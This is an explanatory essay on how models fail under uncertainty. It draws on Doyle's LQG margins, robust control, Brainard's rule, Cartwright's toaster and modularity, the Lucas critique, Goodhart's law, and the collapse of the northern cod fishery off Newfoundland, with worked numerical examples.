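An optimal controller that measures every variable in the system's state has a useful safety margin. It keeps the system stable even if the actuator, which carries out the controller's commands, is only a little more than half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger. An LQG controller usually measures only some of the variables and uses the model to estimate the rest. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this kind of controller has no guaranteed safety margin.

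Doyle proved this with a counterexample that has two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w  
dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

Here u is the controller's command, w is random noise, and m is the strength of the actuator. The controller gets a noisy measurement of x₁ only, and its model assumes that m = 1. The system becomes unstable if m is larger than

1 + 1/(d·f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

The number σ is the intensity of the noise w, and q is how heavily the designer penalises errors compared with control effort. As σ and q increase, the permitted error in m shrinks towards zero:

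| σ and q | Extra actuator strength that makes the system unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

Every controller in this table is optimal for its model. With σ and q at 10,000, an actuator 0.01% stronger than the model assumes makes the errors grow without limit. Doyle shows that the tolerance for a weaker actuator can also become arbitrarily small. The same problem can occur in systems that, unlike this one, are stable without a controller.

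Many LQG controllers have good margins, but Doyle showed that optimality doesn't guarantee them, so engineers have to check each design. He also suggested designing the estimator as if the system had certain extra sources of noise. This makes the controller perform slightly worse on the model but may help it tolerate errors in the model.

More data reduces the model's error but doesn't remove it. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) proves a lower limit on the performance loss of a controller learned from a fixed set of recorded data. The limit depends on how informative the data are and on how sharply performance drops when the model's parameters are wrong.

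### Designing for a set of models

In robust control, the designer addresses this problem by replacing the single model with a set of models and looking for a controller that works acceptably for all of them.

In the delay example, suppose an engineer knows only that the delay is between 0.5 and 2 seconds. The longest delay sets the limit, so the gain has to be below 1.57/2, or about 0.79, for the system to be stable in every case. Ruling out overshoot as well requires a gain of at most 0.37/2, or about 0.18.

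This protection makes the controller slower. If the delay turns out to be 0.5 seconds, a controller with a gain of 0.18 takes about 11 seconds to remove 90% of an error. An engineer who knew the delay could have used a gain of 0.74 and removed the same amount in 1.8 seconds without overshooting. Frank describes the same trade-off between performance and robustness in control design generally. A wider set of models usually makes the trade-off worse, because the controller has to handle a larger number of unlikely cases.

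If the true system lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the delay is actually 3 seconds. A gain of 0.7, which is stable for every delay in the set, produces growing swings because 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 exceeds the stability limit. A gain of 0.18 stays stable up to a delay of about 8.5 seconds, but at 3 seconds it now overshoots. Robust control therefore depends less on any one model, but the engineer still has to choose the set and can leave something important out of it, as with a single model.

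### Brainard's rule for an uncertain effect

Feedback is less useful when measurements arrive long after the action. A central bank may have to wait a year or more to see the full effect of a change in interest rates, so it has to decide how far to raise or lower them before it knows how well its policy works.

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, analysed this problem. Suppose an action of size a produces a result of b·a, and the target is 10. The effect b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so it has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The loss is the square of the distance from the target. On average it is

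expected loss = (a − 10)² + 0.25·a²

The first term is the loss from missing the target on average. The second is the loss from uncertainty about the action's effect, and it grows with the size of the action.

Someone who ignored the uncertainty would choose a = 10. The result would be 5 or 15, with a loss of 25 either way. The best choice is a = 8, which gives 4 or 12. The losses are then 36 and 4, with an average of 20. In general,

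best action = target × mean effect / (mean effect² + standard deviation²)

which is 10 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 8 here.

The rule applies only to uncertainty about the action's effect. If the effect were known to be 1, but an unpredictable event would also change the result by an amount that averages zero, the best action would still be 10, because doing less wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from that event.

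In an extreme case, the best action under the rule is to do nothing. If a drug is equally likely to raise or lower an outcome by the same amount, its mean effect is zero, so the best dose is also zero. This might happen when two kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects.

A cautious first step also shows how large the effect is, provided the effect stays the same and the result can be measured accurately. If an action of 8 produces a result of 4, the effect must be 0.5 per unit of action, so the next action should be 20. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends Brainard's analysis to decisions over time and finds that gradual adjustment is generally best in that model.

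### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Much research since 1967 has shown that caution, whether through weaker or more gradual action, isn't always the right response to uncertainty about an effect, as Reinhart (2003) notes in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*.

One reason is that the best action depends on the goal. With the same two possible effects, 0.5 and 1.5, different goals lead to very different choices:

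| Goal | Best action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average squared error | 8 | 4 or 12 |
| Smallest worst-case error | 10 | 5 or 15 |
| Certainty of reaching at least 10 | 20 | 10 or 30 |

The last goal makes sense when falling short would be a disaster and overshooting would only be wasteful, as when firefighters must stop a fire from reaching a town. If they knew the effect was 1, an action of 10 would be enough, so uncertainty doubles the best action to 20.

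Uncertainty about how long a problem will last can also justify a stronger response. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) cites Söderström (2002), who showed that a central bank should respond more aggressively if it doesn't know how persistent inflation shocks are.

Uncertainty about how much of an error will last can justify a larger correction. Suppose the error is 10, and removing an amount a carries a penalty of a². Whatever remains adds a penalty equal to its square this year, and the part that lasts into next year adds its own square. If half is certain to last, the total penalty is lowest when a is about 5.6. If it is equally likely that all or none will last, the average fraction is still a half, but the best value of a rises to 6. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, the risk that the whole error will last outweighs the chance that it will disappear.

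Banque de France's own argument is about what people expect the central bank to do. Suppose a shock would push inflation 10 units above target, and each unit of above-target inflation that people expect adds another unit. A bank that follows Brainard's rule with the numbers above offsets 80% of the total on average. People foresee this and expect inflation 2.5 units above target. The total pressure is then 12.5 units, and the bank's action is 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. The bank does as much as if it had ignored the uncertainty, but inflation is still 2.5 units too high on average. Banque de France finds that if people take time to learn about the shock, the central bank can be cautious at first but must eventually set the interest rate it would have set if it had ignored the uncertainty.

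## When intervening changes the relationships in the model

The central bank ran into difficulty because people foresaw its policy and changed their expectations. Most causal models don't allow for this. To calculate the effect of do(X = x), we replace the equation for X and keep all the others. This assumes that the action doesn't change how the rest of the system works, which philosophers call modularity. In the room with two light bulbs, modularity holds if unscrewing bulb 1 doesn't affect bulb 2 or its wiring.

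### A rack bolted to a lever

Without modularity, it is hard to say what the equations in a causal model mean. Suppose three variables always satisfy

Y = 2X  
Z = X + 3Y

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X, so a model with Y = 2X and Z = 7X fits the same observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a pair of models like this to show that they still make different predictions about interventions. If X is 1 and someone sets Y to 0, the first model predicts that Z will be 1, and the second predicts 7. Each prediction assumes that the equation for Z still holds after the intervention on Y.

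In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) connects causal explanation with relationships that stay the same under interventions. Econometricians call these relationships autonomous. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) rely on modularity to argue that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate their effects is already committed to the causal Markov condition.

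Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replies that many causal systems aren't modular, and gives a toaster as an example. When the toaster gets hot enough, a sensor completes a circuit, which releases a lever. The lever pushes the toast rack open and breaks the circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so the rack can't move separately.

Suppose someone holds the toaster's rack in place with a finger. In a model with the equations "the rack moves if the lever moves" and "the circuit breaks if the lever moves", this is an intervention on the rack alone, so the model predicts that the lever will still move and break the circuit. In the real toaster, the finger also holds the lever, so the circuit doesn't break.

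One could remove the bolt first. Daniel Hausman defends modularity by arguing that each effect has some causes of its own, even if it shares its main cause with other effects, and the bolt might be one of these. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the toaster work as it does, not a cause operating within it, so removing it produces a different machine with different causal laws. She also points out that if all causal systems were modular in her sense, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse.

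Woodward's account only requires a definite answer to what would happen if the intervention took place, even if nobody can carry it out. For example, nobody can move the moon without disturbing anything else, but we can use physics to work out how the tides would change if someone did. This is a good defence of the claim that the lever moves the rack, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict what effect their finger will have.

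The dispute about the wider argument continued. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their case, and restated it. In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), Cartwright still considered the proof invalid.

Cartwright points out that in medical trials, giving someone a pill can help them recover because they feel cared for, apart from any effect of the drug. Researchers usually give the control group a dummy pill so that this effect cancels out when they compare the groups, rather than look for a way to deliver the drug without it. They could similarly subtract the effects of exercise that don't come from weight loss.

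### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a change in economic policy alters the relationships that economists use to predict its effects, because those relationships depend on what people expect. This argument is now called the Lucas critique, and his paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, greatly influenced how economists build models.

Suppose unemployment, in per cent, follows the equation

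unemployment = 5 − ½ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. For many years, inflation has varied around 2% and people have expected 2%. An economist who has no data on expectations will find that

unemployment = 6 − ½ × inflation

This fits the data perfectly, and implies that the government can keep unemployment at 3% by keeping inflation at 6%. The table shows what happens if it tries:

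| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Inflation rises unexpectedly | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| People come to expect it | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| The government returns to 2% | 6% | 2% | 7% |

The first equation is right in all four rows, but the economist's is right only in the first two, because its 6 is 5 plus half of the 2% inflation that past policy had led people to expect. In the economist's model, setting inflation changes another equation, so the model isn't modular. Adding a variable for expected inflation and an equation for how people form their expectations solves the problem in this example.

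Using more past data may not help. Suppose that whenever inflation has departed from 2%, half of the difference has lasted into the following year. People who know this will expect 1% plus half of last year's inflation. An economist who includes last year's inflation will then find that

unemployment = 5.5 − ½ × inflation + ¼ × last year's inflation

This predicts that permanent inflation of 6% will keep unemployment at 5.5 − 3 + 1.5 = 4%. Once people expect 6% inflation, however, unemployment will be 5%. Economists had used most of the major models to test whether permanent inflation could permanently lower unemployment, and the models implied that it could. Lucas argued that these tests were irrelevant because they used coefficients that would change under such a policy.

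Even the ½ in the first equation may change. In Lucas's own model, sellers know the price of what they sell but not the general price level. Suppose a baker finds that the price of bread is 4% higher than expected. If people want more bread, it makes sense to bake more, but if all prices have risen, it doesn't. The baker's best guess is that the share of the increase due to demand for bread is

variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

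If the general price level and relative prices have equal variances, the baker treats 2 percentage points of the increase as demand for bread. If the government surprises people so often that the general price level has three times the variance of relative prices, the baker treats only 1 point as demand for bread and increases production by half as much. The ½ in the unemployment equation would then fall to ¼. Surprise inflation therefore becomes less effective if a government keeps using it.

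Lucas also calculated how much expectations matter for a tax credit that makes machinery cheaper for firms. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of a credit that the United States introduced in 1962, assuming that firms thought it was permanent. If firms instead expected such a credit to be unavailable for five years on average and then available for one, switching it on would raise the amount of capital they want about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would, because they would hurry to buy machines before it ended. Lucas expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller in a model that allowed for delays in investment.

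Lucas accepted that economists' models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, which works while the relationships the equations describe change slowly. But a model can forecast next quarter well and still be wrong about the effects of a new policy. Lucas proposed modelling a policy as a rule, such as "raise spending whenever unemployment is above 6%", and estimating how people's behaviour depends on the rule. This approach works only if people know and understand the rule, so he concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

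### How much the critique matters in practice

Lucas's argument shows that equations can change when policy does, but not how much they change. He pointed to the inflation of the early 1970s. Economists' equations had roughly predicted its first phase, but not the later rise in unemployment at any given rate of inflation.

Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was criticising, had other explanations for this, including the rise in oil prices. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, reports that these economists rejected the critique as a general principle and thought its practical importance should be tested with data.

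Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation database that cited Lucas's paper. They found "virtually no evidence" that supported the critique empirically. They also describe tests that count against it. These tests check whether an equation's coefficients changed when policy changed. In the United Kingdom, for example, the equation for how much money people want to hold stayed stable. They say that numerous other studies had similar results.

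The economist Jesper Lindé replied in 2001 by simulating an economy in which the critique was true and important. Such tests usually failed to detect it in samples as small as economists normally have.

Suppose a new policy raises expected inflation from 2% to 3%, which raises unemployment by half a percentage point at any given rate of inflation. If other influences cause unemployment to vary by about 1 point from year to year, and we have five years of data from each side of the change, the standard error of the difference between the two periods is √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.6 points. The shift is smaller than that, so we would probably not notice it.

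Ericsson and Irons's review is still good evidence against assuming that every policy change makes every equation useless. But most of the policy changes in such data are modest. An equation's stability under modest changes is weak evidence that it would hold under an untried policy, such as tripling the inflation rate and keeping it there.

### Goodhart's law

People often confuse the Lucas critique with Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975 while discussing British monetary policy. The law is that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People now mostly apply it to measures that stop tracking what they are supposed to measure.

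Suppose a call centre wants to solve as many customers' problems as possible. Each worker answers 10 calls an hour and solves 90% of the problems, or 9 an hour. The manager can't easily observe whether a problem is solved, so she uses the number of calls as a measure and pays a bonus for it. Workers now answer 15 calls an hour, 50% more than before, but solve only 60% of the problems, which is still 9 an hour.

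In the inflation example, by contrast, nobody is trying to improve a statistic. The figures for inflation and unemployment remain accurate, but the relationship between them changes because people's expectations change. The government therefore needs a model of expectations, whereas the call centre needs a better measure, such as a customer survey. Both problems can occur together when a central bank targets one measure of the money supply. Banks may move business into accounts the measure excludes, and people may also change how much inflation they expect.

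### Northern cod

A measure can also fail without anyone changing their expectations or trying to game it. *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* (Myers and Cadigan, 1994) describes the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador as once the largest cod fishery in the world. In July 1992, Canada banned commercial fishing of the stock, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

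Nobody can count the cod in the sea, so scientists estimated the stock partly from catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes caught per hour of trawling. The usual model is

catch per hour = catchability × size of the stock

Catchability is the fraction of the stock that an hour of trawling catches. If it is one millionth, a catch of 1 tonne an hour means a stock of 1 million tonnes. But suppose the stock halves while catchability doubles. Trawlers will still catch 1 tonne an hour, so the model will still give a stock of 1 million tonnes. A government that wants to take a fifth of the stock will allow a catch of 200,000 tonnes, which is two fifths of the 500,000 tonnes that remain.

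Something like this seems to have happened. Research vessels surveyed the cod by trawling in many places, including ones where a fishing boat wouldn't bother to go. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports how their catches changed:

| Catch in one survey tow | Share of tows in 1981 | Share of tows in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
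| More than 500 kg | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |

The areas with a moderate number of fish had nearly disappeared, but there were as many dense groups as before. Suppose tows in sparse, moderate and dense areas caught 20, 250 and 800 kg on average. The survey's average catch would have fallen from about 82 to 36 kg, while a skipper who could find the dense groups would still have caught 800 kg. The dense groups' share of the fish would also have risen from 15% to a third, so the same catch would have removed a much larger part of the stock. After 1992, the dense groups disappeared too.

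Researchers disagree about why the cod stayed so easy to catch. The same study suggests that fish from the surrounding areas kept joining the dense groups as boats fished them, and finds no sign that the stock moved south. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* argues that it did move south, because of the climate, changes in the small fish that cod eat, and the long-term effects of fishing. All the measures of abundance rose in the south while the stock as a whole declined. Cod caught there in the early 1990s also resembled northern cod in traits such as the number of vertebrae and the amount of natural antifreeze they could produce. This is good evidence that at least some northern fish had moved. Under both explanations, catchability rose as the stock fell, so the model's assumption of constant catchability was wrong.

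Some catch rates did fall. In *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, fishermen who worked near the shore reported declines of 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets over the 12 years before the ban. These figures may understate the decline, since the fishermen also used larger traps and finer nets, and left their nets in the water longer. A net counted as one unit of effort whether it stayed in the water for one day or two. The study also estimates that unreported catches near the shore may have trebled.

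This is closer to Cartwright's toaster than to Goodhart's law. Skippers wanted high catch rates because they wanted fish, and they would have gone to the densest groups even if no scientist had used their records. But by reducing the stock, their fishing changed the relationship between the stock and the catch rate.

Catch rates may not fully explain the bad estimates. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, warns that researchers haven't confirmed all the supposed lessons of the collapse with data, and examines the one about catch rates. The scientists also had survey data, which could mislead them in another way. Myers and Cadigan explain that the analysis treated errors in the survey's counts of different age groups as independent. Suppose each of five age groups has a 10% chance of looking far too numerous in a given year. If the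 errors are independent, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000, so an analyst would conclude that the fish were there. If one lucky tow can inflate all five counts together, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. When the counts later fell, the assessors concluded that many cod had died of natural causes.

### Overfishing and other explanations

Most studies attribute the collapse to fishing. A rival explanation is that too few young fish were surviving to join the stock. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993 and found no drop in the number of young fish in the generations that mattered most. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) finds that the death rate from fishing rose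 as the populations fell, as we would expect if catchability was rising.

Other researchers argue that environmental changes across the North Atlantic slowed cod growth and reduced the number of young fish in the 1980s. They can also point out that survey estimates of northern cod in the open sea kept falling steeply after the ban stopped commercial fishing. Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) say that careful analysts found overfishing alone to be the best explanation, but that cold water may have made overfishing easier by crowding the cod together. The evidence that fishing was the main cause seems strong, but the environment could have made matters worse, because a slower-growing stock can support only a smaller catch.

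### Who was responsible for the excess catch

The quotas of 1988 and 1989 help separate errors in the model from errors by the people who used it. For 1988, the government allowed a cod catch of 266,000 tonnes, based on assessments that were far too optimistic. Early in 1989, its scientists revised their estimates and concluded that boats had been catching cod at roughly twice the intended rate or more. Meeting the government's own target would have required a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set it at 235,000 tonnes.

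By the revised estimate, the 1988 quota was 141,000 tonnes too high, mainly because of the model. The 1989 quota was 110,000 tonnes too high, but that was a political decision, because the minister had the new estimate. Even the new estimate was probably too optimistic, so the model contributed to the later losses too. A more cautious approach, as in robust control, would have been to choose a quota that was safe for a range of possible catchabilities.

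*Unnatural Disaster* (2000), by the advocacy group Probe International, argues that politics destroyed the fishery. That is a reasonable description of the 1989 decision, but it doesn't explain the earlier years well, because quotas then mostly followed the scientific advice and were still much too high.

The two kinds of error were also connected. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, point out that optimistic long-term forecasts can encourage an industry to grow too large, as well as producing quotas that are too high. By the time the scientists corrected their estimates, many jobs in Newfoundland depended on the old ones, which made it much harder for a minister to halve the catch.
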